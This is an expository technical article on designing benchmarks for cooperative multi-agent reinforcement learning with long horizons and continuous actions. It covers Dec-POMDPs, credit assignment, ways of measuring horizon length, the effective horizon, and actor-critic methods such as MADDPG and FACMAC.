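# Benchmarks for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning with long horizons and continuous actions

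## What cooperative multi-agent benchmarks are for

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several decision-making programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to maximise one shared reward. Each agent might control one robot or one unit in a video game. Researchers compare MARL methods on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of simulated tasks with agreed scoring rules, and the choice of tasks limits what any comparison can show. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) consists of short battles in which each unit picks its next move from a list. Multi-Agent MuJoCo divides the joints of a simulated robot among several agents, so actions are continuous and episodes are long, but it gives a reward at every step. A method can therefore do well on both without learning fine motor control from delayed rewards.

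### Two robots and one load

In *Multi-Quadruped Cooperative Object Transport* (2025), four-legged robots with one arm each carry a load they cannot grasp. They have to pinch it between them, lift together and keep pressing while they walk, without exchanging messages. *Learning Multi-Humanoid Pickup and Transport via Decentralized Object-Centric Control* (2026) describes a similar task for humanoid robots, with payloads of 0.5 to 1.5 kg.

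At each time step, every robot receives an observation made up of its own sensor readings, such as joint angles, contact forces and a partial view of the box. It responds with an action, such as a vector of joint torques. The team then receives a shared reward, a single number that might be 1 when the box reaches its destination and 0 at every other step. A robot's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. An episode runs from the starting position until the simulator resets, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Training adjusts the policies to increase the expected return.

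The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, motivated it with much the same picture, two robots pushing a box. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it as a tuple, which reads as follows once the starting distribution $b_0$ has a place of its own:

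$$\left(\mathbb{I},\ \mathbb{S},\ b_0,\ \{\mathbb{A}_i\},\ T,\ R,\ \{\mathbb{O}_i\},\ O,\ \gamma,\ \mathcal{H}\right)$$

- $\mathbb{I}$ is the set of agents, here the two robots.
- $\mathbb{S}$ is the set of states. A state describes everything relevant in the simulator: both bodies, the box, the floor. A distribution $b_0$ supplies the starting state.
- $\mathbb{A}_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$. All agents act at once, and their choices together form the joint action $\mathbf{a}$.
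- $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ turns state $s$ into state $s'$.
- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the shared reward.
- $\mathbb{O}_i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ can receive.
- $O(\mathbf{a}, s', \mathbf{o})$ is the probability that the agents receive the joint observation $\mathbf{o}$ once $\mathbf{a}$ has led to $s'$.
- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor, which shrinks a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its face value.
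- $\mathcal{H}$ is the episode length, the number of decisions each agent makes before the environment resets.

Amato uses finite sets for simplicity, and the definition extends to continuous actions such as torques. The team's aim is a joint policy $\pi = \langle \pi_1, \dots, \pi_n \rangle$ that maximises the expected discounted return

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\mathcal{H}-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right].$$

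Each $\pi_i$ may depend only on agent $i$'s own history $h_i$, its past observations and actions. This restriction makes the problem decentralised. A recurrent policy keeps a memory of that history, while a feed-forward policy uses only the current observation. Amato notes that feed-forward policies can be arbitrarily worse, though they suffice in some simpler problems. If the box blocks a robot's view of its partner, for instance, the robot may need to remember where the partner last stood.

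Separate views make the problem far harder than it would be for one controller with all the information. With 2 actions, 2 observations and 10 steps, a single agent already has roughly $10^{308}$ deterministic policies, because a policy has to fix an action for every possible history. Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best joint policy over a finite horizon is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, which rules out any polynomial-time algorithm. Such an algorithm does exist for a single agent that observes the full state. These are worst-case results, so a particular simulated task can formally be a Dec-POMDP and still be solved by a simple policy.

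### Training together, acting apart

The robots must act on their own observations, but they can learn from more information because training mostly happens in a simulator, where the full state is available. In centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), the algorithm may use the state and every agent's observations and actions during training, but at execution each policy receives only its own agent's history. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CTDE as the dominant paradigm in cooperative MARL. Amato knows of no formal definition of CTDE, and includes any method that trains with information the agents will lack at execution.

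Independent PPO (IPPO) uses very little of this freedom. It trains each agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a single-agent method, and treats the teammates as part of the environment. PPO trains an actor, which is the policy, and a critic $V$, which estimates the return still to come. The advantage measures how much better an action turned out than the critic forecast, and its simplest form is $A_i = r_t + \gamma V(o_{i,t+1}) - V(o_{i,t})$. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable, within limits. If $\rho$ is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, each agent maximises the average of $\min(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon) A_i)$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of an action with a positive advantage by more than 20% does not increase the objective further. The limit seems to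 matter more in teams, since every agent's environment changes as its teammates learn. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, removed the clipping and got poor results on all six maps they studied, and a lower learning rate did not make up for it.

Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) keeps each actor the same but gives the critic global information, such as the simulator's state or all agents' observations. The policies stay decentralised because the critic isn't used at execution. (Amato regards giving the critic only the state, without the agents' histories, as a common theoretical mistake.) How much the extra information helps varies a good deal. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) found that MAPPO and IPPO performed similarly on most SMAC maps,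 but in the five-player version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, MAPPO averaged 23.04 points and IPPO 20.75. *Shape Formation for the Cooperative Transportation of Arbitrary Objects* (2026) also used MAPPO to train robots to move under an irregular object and spread out to share its weight.

Value-factorisation methods learn the joint action value $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$, the expected return if the team takes joint action $\mathbf{a}$ after joint history $\mathbf{h}$ and then follows its policies. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so these methods build the joint value from one function per agent, $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add the agents' values. QMIX, described in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020), passes them through a mixing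 network whose weights depend on the state and are never negative. The joint value $Q_{tot}$ therefore never falls when one agent's value rises ($\partial Q_{tot} / \partial Q_i \geq 0$). If every agent picks its own highest-valued action, the team has picked the joint action with the highest $Q_{tot}$. After training, the agents act using only their $Q_i$, without the mixing network.

Suppose two robots score 10 for lifting a box together, −10 if one lifts alone and drops it, and 0 for holding still. Whether "lift" beats "hold" for one robot depends on what the other does at the same instant, and QMIX cannot represent that because its mixer can only rise with each $Q_i$. QMIX also needs a list of actions from which to take the maximum. Joint torques are continuous and cannot be listed, so factorisation needs changes before it works on them.

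### Who earned the reward, and when

Suppose each robot makes 20 decisions a second, the carry takes 30 seconds, and the only reward comes on arrival. If the box falls at step 400, the two robots have taken 800 actions in total, and the return of 0 counts equally against every action, although the cause may be one robot loosening its grip at step 390.

This is the credit assignment problem. *TAR2* (Kapoor, Tessera et al., 2025) divides it into agent credit assignment, which means identifying the responsible agent, and temporal credit assignment, which means identifying the responsible moment. The temporal problem is older and also affects single agents. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) traces it to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky. The agent problem exists only because the team shares its reward.

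Methods attack the halves in different ways. COMA, an early method with a centralised critic, handles the agent half by comparing the value of what agent $i$ did with the average value of what it might have done, holding the teammates' actions fixed:

$$A_i(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q(\mathbf{h}, a_i', \mathbf{a}_{-i}).$$

Kapoor and colleagues' model assigns credit across both agents and time by splitting a single end-of-episode reward into a share for each agent at each step, $r_{i,t} = w^{\text{agent}}_{i,t}\, w^{\text{temporal}}_t\, r_{\text{episode}}$, with weights that sum to one across agents and across time.

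There is some direct evidence that shared rewards and delayed consequences each make learning harder. Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues (2025) trained MAPPO with teams of increasing size in *Multi-Agent Craftax*, a survival game in which hunger and thirst take many steps to do damage. Returns dropped as teams got larger, but dropped less when each agent received its own reward. In the cooperative version of the game, a small immediate reward for gaining food or water, with a matching penalty for losing it, raised returns noticeably.

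Engineers who want a working robot also make the long-horizon problem easier. The reward in *Multi-Quadruped Cooperative Object Transport* encourages each robot to move as if it were rigidly attached to the load, which gives useful feedback long before the load reaches its destination. The humanoids train alone first and in pairs later. These choices make sense for building robots, but in a benchmark they remove much of the difficulty of long horizons, so scores are a poor measure of how well a method handles delayed rewards.

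### What goes into a benchmark

*Can we hop in general?* (2024) defines a benchmark as having predefined, rankable performance metrics for comparing algorithms. In practice, a MARL benchmark has five parts.

- The tasks, including their reward functions.
- An interface, which fixes what each agent observes, which actions it can take and what extra information a critic may use in training.
- A metric. For SMAC, Yu and colleagues played 32 evaluation games after each training iteration and took the median of the last ten win rates.
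- A budget of environment steps. Yu and colleagues stopped at 10 million on SMAC; Al Omari and colleagues allowed 1 billion.
- Baselines, meaning existing methods with known scores.

Baseline results can depend heavily on implementation details. On the SMAC map corridor, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues compared an 80% median win rate for IPPO with 0% for MAPPO, a figure from concurrent work. Yu and colleagues then got at least 98% for both within 10 million steps on the same map, using a different implementation and different critic inputs. It would therefore have been a serious mistake to draw conclusions about centralised critics from the first pair of numbers. Yu and colleagues gave the competing methods that they re-implemented a hyperparameter search as large as their own, which addresses the problem but requires a lot of computation. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*,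 argue that the computation for a rigorous performance benchmark is often prohibitive, and that the field needs another kind of experiment alongside it.

### When a benchmark is informative

An informative benchmark separates better methods from worse ones, gives low scores to methods that lack the ability it is meant to test, and produces results that predict something beyond the benchmark.

A benchmark's ability to separate algorithms is its easiest property to check and the easiest to lose. Yu and colleagues found that IPPO, QMIX and one version of MAPPO all won more than 95% of games on 12 of 23 SMAC maps, so those maps can no longer rank them. A coarse metric can also hide differences. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) found policies with nearly identical return that coordinated quite differently. Penalising agents for choosing the same job changed their behaviour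 but barely changed the return.

A benchmark can also rank methods reliably by the wrong ability. A policy without memory should do badly on a task meant to test memory. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2026) compared recurrent with feed-forward policies on 37 popular scenarios and found a significant advantage for memory in only 16. This is strong evidence against some of the other 21 as tests of memory, but not against all of them. In Hanabi, one of the 21, players have to reason about cards they cannot see, so the likelier explanation is that IPPO and MAPPO fail to make good use of memory. When memory shows no advantage, the reason may be the task or the learner, and the way to find out is to test a second, stronger method.

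Prediction is the hardest condition, because no experiment inside the benchmark can settle it. *Can we hop in general?* describes it as a hope that the score correlates with performance on a wider class of interesting problems. Al Omari and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. MAPPO finished below both IPPO and a value-based method on the cooperative version of their game, and they conclude that popular MARL methods are overfit to a few familiar environments. I would put modest weight on that, since the final returns were close and each method had three seeds, but the worry is reasonable.

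Meeting the second condition can make the third harder to meet. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses small diagnostic tests that each isolate one capability. Failures on these tests are easy to interpret, but the results may be a poor guide to how a method would perform with a real box and a real partner.

### Four questions for any environment

For a benchmark meant to test long horizons and continuous control together, these conditions turn into four questions.

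- How far apart are actions and their consequences? Episode length does not settle this. An episode of 1,000 steps that pays for progress at every step may demand only a few steps of foresight.
- Do continuous actions matter? An environment can accept any real-valued force and still be solvable by a policy that only ever pushes fully left or fully right.
- Does the task need cooperation? If one robot can drag the box alone while its partner stands idle, a high return is no evidence of teamwork.
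- Do scores still separate methods? They stop doing so when every method succeeds, when every method fails, or when the spread between random seeds is wider than the gap between methods.

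## How to measure how long a task's horizon is

Researchers use "long horizon" for at least five quantities, and a task can be long by one measure and short by the others. The two robots carrying a box illustrate all five.

Episode length, 600 decisions for the 30-second carry, is the easiest to find, because the environment's code fixes it, and the least informative.

The discount horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is a property of the learner, not the task. It is 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 at $\gamma = 0.999$, regardless of episode length.

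Reward delay is the number of steps between an action and the reward that depends on it. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, give it a precise form under the name credit assignment length. Take a history $h$ and a policy $\pi$, and let $G_n^\pi(h, a)$ be the expected discounted sum of the next $n$ rewards if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards. If $a^*$ is a best action under $\pi$, the length is the smallest $n$ at which $a^*$ has pulled ahead of every worse action:

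$$c(h; \pi) = \min\{\, n : G_n^\pi(h, a^*) > G_n^\pi(h, a') \ \text{for every worse action } a' \,\}.$$

Comparing running totals matters even when reward arrives at every step. A robot that lunges forward may earn more reward for speed over ten steps than one that moves carefully, but then fall over, so the careful action has the higher total only after the fall. Ni and colleagues estimated this delay by hand for existing tasks. It was short for a set of simulated-robot tasks with 1,000-step episodes. Episodic MuJoCo has episodes of the same length but withholds all reward until the last step, so its delay is the full 1,000 steps. One memory task had 4,000-step episodes and a delay of at most 225 steps.

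Another measure is the number of subtasks that an agent must finish in order. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a suite of simulated single-agent tasks, lists the minimum number of steps and the number of basic behaviours that its hardest tasks need. A humanoid crossing the largest maze needs about 3,000 steps, all of them walking. A robot arm solving a button puzzle needs about 800 steps and up to 24 presses. Counting presses overstates the number of ordered subtasks, though, because the puzzle is Lights Out, in which each press toggles a button and its neighbours and the order makes no difference. In another OGBench task, the arm must unlock a drawer, open it, put a cube inside and close it, in that order. A benchmark designer should count the subtasks in the longest chain where each one makes the next possible. For the box task, that chain has about four: pinch, lift, walk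 and lower.

Finally, the horizon depends on how long episodes actually last, which can be much shorter than the step limit. If an episode ends when the box falls, and the chance of dropping it is 2% at every step, the average episode lasts about 50 steps, even if the limit is 1,000. The chance of surviving $t$ steps at a failure rate $p$ is $(1-p)^t$, which has the same form as $\gamma^t$, so early failure reduces the weight of distant rewards just as extra discounting does. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a 1% failure rate, the effective discount is about 0.98, which gives a horizon of about 50 steps instead of 100. In a survival game such as Multi-Agent Craftax, the nominal episode length applies only to agents that stay alive.

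### How discounting hides a distant reward

Discounting can remove a long-horizon problem without anyone intending it. The weight $\gamma^t$ of a distant reward depends heavily on the choice of $\gamma$:

| Steps until the reward | Weight at γ = 0.99 | Weight at γ = 0.999 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 160 | 20% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |
| 3,000 | practically 0 | 5% |

At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that is 1,000 steps away is worth less than an immediate reward of 0.0001. An agent that gives up the distant reward for a tiny nearby one is therefore acting optimally under its discounted objective.

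The learner also has to tell good states from slightly better ones, and discounting shrinks the difference between their values. Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use a common reward for goal-reaching tasks, −1 at every step until the agent arrives. The best possible value of a state $d$ steps from the goal is then $-(1-\gamma^d)/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, states 25 and 50 steps from the goal differ in value by about 17, while states 1,000 and 1,025 steps away differ by about 0.001, on a scale from 0 to −100. A neural network is unlikely to detect so small a difference, so its estimates give almost no guidance about which way to go.

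At $\gamma = 0.999$, the gap between the two distant states grows to about 9, on a scale that runs to 1,000. However, the learner then has to estimate a sum over many more steps, and its errors can spread further. No discount suits every task, but a comparison at $\gamma = 0.99$ on a task with a 1,000-step delay mostly tests the effect of the discount.

### More decisions per second

A ten-second task takes 200 decisions at 20 Hz and 1,000 at 100 Hz, but the plan is the same and no harder to make. A designer can make an episode five times as long in steps by editing one line of a configuration file.

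Changing the frequency without changing the discount also changes the problem. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the discount horizon covers 5 seconds at 20 Hz but only 1 second at 100 Hz, and the weight of a reward ten seconds away falls from 13% to 0.004%. Keeping the same weights in real time at 100 Hz requires $\gamma' = 0.99^{1/5} \approx 0.998$. Returns need adjusting too, since a reward of 1 per step adds up to 200 over ten seconds at 20 Hz and 1,000 at 100 Hz. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) handles this by multiplying each reward by the length of the time step. It tests a four-second control task at intervals of 40, 80 and 120 milliseconds, which give 100, 50 and about 33 decisions.

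However, the extra decisions can make a task harder to learn but also allow better behaviour. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) reports that standard Q-learning gets worse as time steps shrink, even with a suitably adjusted discount. An action that lasts a few milliseconds barely changes anything, so the values of different actions become almost equal and the learner cannot rank them. In some of the experiments in *ACERAC* (2021), a time step ten times finer brought very high rewards, apparently because those tasks need fast reactions. *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a trade-off in which a higher frequency allows more policies but needs more data.

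A fairly easy way to test for padding is to hold each action for several steps, retrain with a discount adjusted to match, and compare the best returns before and after. If they hardly change, the extra decisions added little besides length. If they drop, the task needs quick corrections, as keeping a grip on a shared load probably does. Quick corrections do make a task harder, but they require fast reactions rather than planning ahead.

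### Effective horizon

The effective horizon measures how hard it is to find the right actions, which none of the quantities above does. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proposes this measure. It is roughly the number of steps an algorithm must search exhaustively before random behaviour is good enough to evaluate what comes next.

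The definition comes from a deliberately simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). At the first time step, GORP tries every possible sequence of $k$ actions. After each sequence it acts at random until the episode ends, repeats this $m$ times and averages the returns. It keeps the first action of the best sequence, moves to the next time step and starts again. With $A$ possible actions and $T$ steps per episode, the total cost in environment steps is

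$$T \cdot A^k \cdot m \cdot T = T^2 A^{\,k + \log_A m}.$$

The effective horizon $H$ is the smallest exponent $k + \log_A m$ over all choices of $k$, where for each $k$, $m$ is the smallest value that gives at least an even chance of finding the optimal policy. In the worst case, an algorithm needs about $T A^T / 2$ steps for a task with episode length $T$, so a task with $H$ far below $T$ is far easier than the worst case for its episode length.

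Three versions of one task show what the measure captures. Each has one right action at every step.

- If only a perfect sequence earns a reward, random play almost never finds it, and $H$ is about $T$.
- If every right action earns 1 immediately, $H$ is small and barely grows with $T$.
- If the environment adds up the same points but pays them all at the end, the reward delay jumps to $T$, yet $H$ stays small. Each right action still raises the final total, so averaging random episodes reveals it.

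The last case matters for benchmark design because withholding a progress score until the end of the episode creates a long delay but still makes the search much easier than an all-or-nothing reward does.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the effective horizon on 155 deterministic tasks from Atari games, the Procgen suite and small grid worlds, with episodes of 10 to 200 steps. They ran PPO and DQN, a deep version of Q-learning, for 5 million steps on each task. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual number of steps to solve a task was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN. For the worst-case formula, which uses only episode length and the number of actions, the correlations were 0.24 and 0.15. The effective horizon also predicted whether an algorithm would solve a task with 86% accuracy. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, $H$ is at most 10.2, and both algorithms needed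 under 1.5 million training steps, compared with a worst case of about $10^{25}$.

The evidence is weaker for changes to the reward. Across 77 versions of the grid worlds with added reward hints, predicted and actual speed-ups had a correlation of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. A competing measure did better for DQN, with a correlation of 0.70.

A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), extends the idea to tasks with random outcomes. Its experiments use the same 155 tasks, but repeat the previous action 25% of the time to make them unpredictable. An algorithm from the paper, which explores only at random and then looks a few steps ahead, solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved and none of those on which both failed.

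For continuous control, the effective horizon is still more useful as a concept than as a number to report. Both versions assume a finite list of actions, and computing the original requires a table of every state, which a simulated robot does not have. The term also has other meanings. Ahn and colleagues use it for the number of planning steps left after grouping actions into blocks, while *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (Chung, Lee and Oh, 2026) uses it for $1/(1-\lambda\gamma)$, where $\lambda$ controls how far ahead a value update reaches. Readers should check which meaning a benchmark paper uses.

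### Evidence that distance is a difficulty of its own

The effective horizon concerns exploration. The best controlled evidence that longer tasks are also harder for another reason comes from offline learning, where a single agent learns from a fixed dataset without exploring.

OGBench puts each of three simulated bodies into mazes of increasing size. The bodies are a point mass, a four-legged "ant" with 8 joints and a humanoid with 21. The agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal position. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five goals and eight random seeds, for some of the methods that Park and colleagues ran on their standard datasets.

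| Body and method | Medium maze | Large maze | Giant maze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point mass, GCIQL | 53 | 34 | 0 |
| Point mass, QRL | 82 | 86 | 68 |
| Ant, GCIQL | 71 | 34 | 0 |
| Ant, CRL | 95 | 83 | 16 |
| Ant, HIQL | 96 | 91 | 65 |
| Humanoid, CRL | 60 | 24 | 3 |
| Humanoid, HIQL | 89 | 49 | 12 |

GCIQL is a form of Q-learning, QRL learns values that behave like distances, CRL learns to recognise which states lead to which goals, and HIQL uses one policy to choose nearby subgoals and another to reach them. The point mass shows the effect of distance most clearly because steering it takes almost no motor skill. Even so, GCIQL's success rate with it fell from 53% to 0% as the maze grew. Complex bodies add to the difficulty. In the medium maze, CRL succeeded 95% of the time with the ant and 60% with the humanoid. These results don't perfectly isolate the effect of distance, since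 a bigger maze also has more places to learn about.

Ahn and colleagues more cleanly separated failures of movement from failures of long-distance guidance. They kept HIQL's trained low-level policy, which moves the joints, and replaced the policy that chooses subgoals with an oracle that always pointed to the next maze cell on the shortest path. On many of the eight mazes, HIQL's success rate rose from below 20% to around 90%. The robots could walk well enough, but HIQL failed to guide them over long distances. Along near-optimal routes of 250 to 2,000 steps, the learned values were accurate near the goal, but far from it they were often lower for a later state than for an earlier one.

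Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) then tested whether more data would solve the problem in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*. They generated datasets of 1 million to 1 billion transitions for four of the hardest OGBench-style tasks, including a version with eight cubes to arrange. On a 20-button puzzle, a standard method called SAC+BC scored 17%, 19%, 19% and 16% as the data grew a thousandfold. With 10 million transitions, it solved one of the five goals almost every time and never solved the other four. Larger networks, with up to 591 million parameters, did not fix this in general. The same methods mostly did well on versions with two cubes or 16 buttons.

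Those easier versions also have fewer combinations to learn, so a comparison that changes only the learning rule is more convincing. SAC+BC is a one-step method, which moves its estimate towards the next reward plus its own estimate at the following step. An $n$-step version adds up $n$ real rewards before it relies on an estimate. With $n = 25$ and 1 billion transitions, success on the 20-button puzzle rose from 16% to 71%. In the giant humanoid maze, the version with $n = 50$ reached 82% after 1 million training updates, compared with 5% for the one-step version. But on a 24-button puzzle with 100 million transitions, success rose only from 14% to 21%, and with eight cubes both versions stayed at 0%. Only methods that also split the policy into subgoals and actions had any success with eight cubes, and none got above 27% with the full dataset.

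A small artificial task, a chain of $H$ states with two actions in each, helps explain the mechanism. The correct action moves the agent forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The datasets covered every state and action evenly, which rules out poor exploration as a cause, and there was no discounting. The experiment compared one-step with 64-step DQN as the chain grew from 256 to 4,096 states. Both methods have the same correct values to learn, but at the greatest length information from the goal has to pass through about 4,096 successive estimates in one-step DQN and 64 in the 64-step version. One-step DQN deteriorated faster. Its step-to-step errors were similar to those of the 64-step version, but its errors against the true values were much larger and grew with distance from the goal.

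Value errors matter because they turn into wrong actions. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, restate an earlier result for an agent on a line that can step towards a goal $T$ steps away or away from it. If value errors grow in proportion to distance, with noise level $\sigma$, the chance of a wrong step is

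$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt{2}}{\sigma\sqrt{T^2+1}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$ this is 8% at 10 steps, 44% at 100 and 49% at 1,000, which is close to tossing a coin. Choosing a subgoal 10 steps away first cuts the error at 100 steps to about 15%. The noise model is an assumption, but it fits the pattern that Ahn and colleagues measured.

*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that shortening the horizon by learning only from fixed-length segments can make optimal and suboptimal policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data. A benchmark should therefore include some tasks in which a bad choice looks harmless for longer than any commonly used segment. For example, a grip might hold on flat ground but fail on a ramp 500 steps later.

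### What carries over to teams

Errors can probably build up in the same way over a long episode in value-factorisation methods such as QMIX, because they also learn by moving estimates towards later estimates. IPPO and MAPPO are less prone to this if their critics learn from returns over many steps, as is common in PPO. The offline experiments did not test either method.

The remedy may work less well in a team. When a learner adds up 25 recorded rewards, those rewards depend on what the agent did at the time, which may not be what its current policy would do. They also depend on what its teammates did at the time, and all the policies change during training. The success rates do not carry over, because they come from a single agent learning offline from plentiful data, which involves neither exploration nor dividing credit among teammates.

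The growing number of joint actions also makes exploration harder. With two robots and 5 actions each, a random team picks a particular joint action once in 25 tries on average, compared with once in 5 for a single robot. Because $A$ is the base of the logarithm in the effective horizon, values of $H$ are not comparable between teams of different sizes. The number of environment steps, $T^2 A^H$, is a better comparison.

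A team benchmark can use the OGBench design directly by lengthening the route while keeping the robots, load and reward the same. A drop in score then suggests that the added distance is the cause. The benchmark should also include an oracle that supplies the next waypoint, to check that the team can still carry the load when it doesn't have to plan the route.

### What to record

For each task, a benchmark should publish the decisions per episode, the median reward delay, the discount and the control frequency. The two-robot carry shows why all four belong together:

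| | Reward on arrival only | Reward for progress at every step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control frequency | 20 Hz | 20 Hz |
| Decisions per episode | 600 | 600 |
| Median reward delay | 300 steps (15 s) | about 1 step (0.05 s) |
| Discount | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weight of the reward at the median delay | 5% | 99% |

The dense rewards usual in locomotion suites put them in the right-hand column, whatever their length.

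When reward comes only on arrival, the delay for an action at step $t$ is the number of steps left, and the median delay is half the episode. Otherwise, the delay can be measured by saving the simulator's state at random points in episodes from a competent team, replacing one robot's action with a worse one, letting the same policies continue in both cases, and counting the steps until the original action's total reward exceeds the replacement's. With continuous actions, the replacement has to be clearly different, since changing a torque by a thousandth may never produce a measurable gap. The median delay summarizes a task better than the maximum, which Ni and colleagues use in their definition, because one late bonus can make the maximum long in a task where the other rewards are immediate.

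Papers should report both the limit on decisions per episode set in the code and the median number each trained method reached, with separate medians for successful and failed episodes. In a box-carrying task, for example, a short episode may mean the team delivered the box early or dropped it immediately.

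## What continuous actions change, and how to check that they matter

QMIX and other value-based methods need a list of actions to maximize over, both to choose an action and to compute their learning target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$. Joint torques are continuous and cannot be listed, so the network has to take them as an input and return a single value. The program then has to search for the maximum of a function with many local peaks, at every decision and for every training example.

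### Learning an actor: MADDPG

The usual way to avoid the search is to train a second network, the actor, to output a good action directly. PPO already has an actor, which for continuous actions typically outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian (a bell curve) for each joint, and the agent samples from it. IPPO and MAPPO therefore need little change to control torques.

MADDPG, which Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, uses the critic's slope instead of sampled advantages. Each agent $i$ has a deterministic actor $\mu_i$, which maps its observation $o_i$ to one action, and a centralised critic $Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, where $\mathbf{x}$ can be all the agents' observations. Training draws past steps from a store called the replay buffer, $\mathcal{D}$, and moves the critic towards

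$$y = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i'\big(\mathbf{x}', \mu_1'(o_1'), \dots, \mu_N'(o_N')\big),$$

where $Q_i'$ and $\mu_j'$ are slowly updated copies of the networks. The actors' own choices stand where the maximum used to be. The actor then follows

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_i} \mu_i(o_i)\ \nabla_{a_i} Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N)\big|_{a_i = \mu_i(o_i)}\Big].$$

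The right-hand factor is the direction in which a small change in torque would raise the expected return. The left-hand factor converts that direction into a change in the actor's weights. The method suits continuous actions because this direction is defined only when an action can change by small amounts. The critic is also easier to train than an independent learner's critic because it receives the state and every agent's action as input. Given those inputs, the distribution of the next state does not depend on how the teammates' policies change during training.

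### Factoring the critic: FACMAC

MADDPG's critic takes everyone's observations and actions as one long input, which grows with the team. Its actor update also has a flaw: agent $i$'s action comes from its current policy, but its teammates' actions come from the buffer and may be long out of date. Peng, Rashid and colleagues (2020), in *FACMAC*, changed both. Their critic combines one value per agent, as QMIX does:

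$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}, s) = g\big(s, Q_1(h_1, a_1), \dots, Q_n(h_n, a_n)\big).$$

It learns from a target of the same form as MADDPG's, with the shared reward. The actors follow a centralised gradient, in which every action comes from a current policy:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\nabla_\theta \boldsymbol{\mu}\ \nabla_{\boldsymbol{\mu}} Q_{tot}\big(\mathbf{h}, \mu_1(h_1), \dots, \mu_n(h_n), s\big)\Big].$$

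Because the actors choose the actions, the mixing function $g$ doesn't have to rise with each agent's value. The critic can then represent the lift-or-hold choice that QMIX cannot.

Peng and colleagues tested the centralised gradient on a game in which two agents each pick a number. The reward rises along a narrow diagonal path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), with a small penalty everywhere else, so an agent that moves alone leaves the path. MADDPG got stuck in a local optimum, while MADDPG with the centralised gradient reached the best solution. Peng and colleagues credit optimising all the actions jointly. By the chain rule, at least for actors with separate weights, agent $i$'s part of the joint gradient is the MADDPG formula with the teammates' current actions in place of their recorded ones. This suggests a narrower explanation, that the improvement comes from using current actions.

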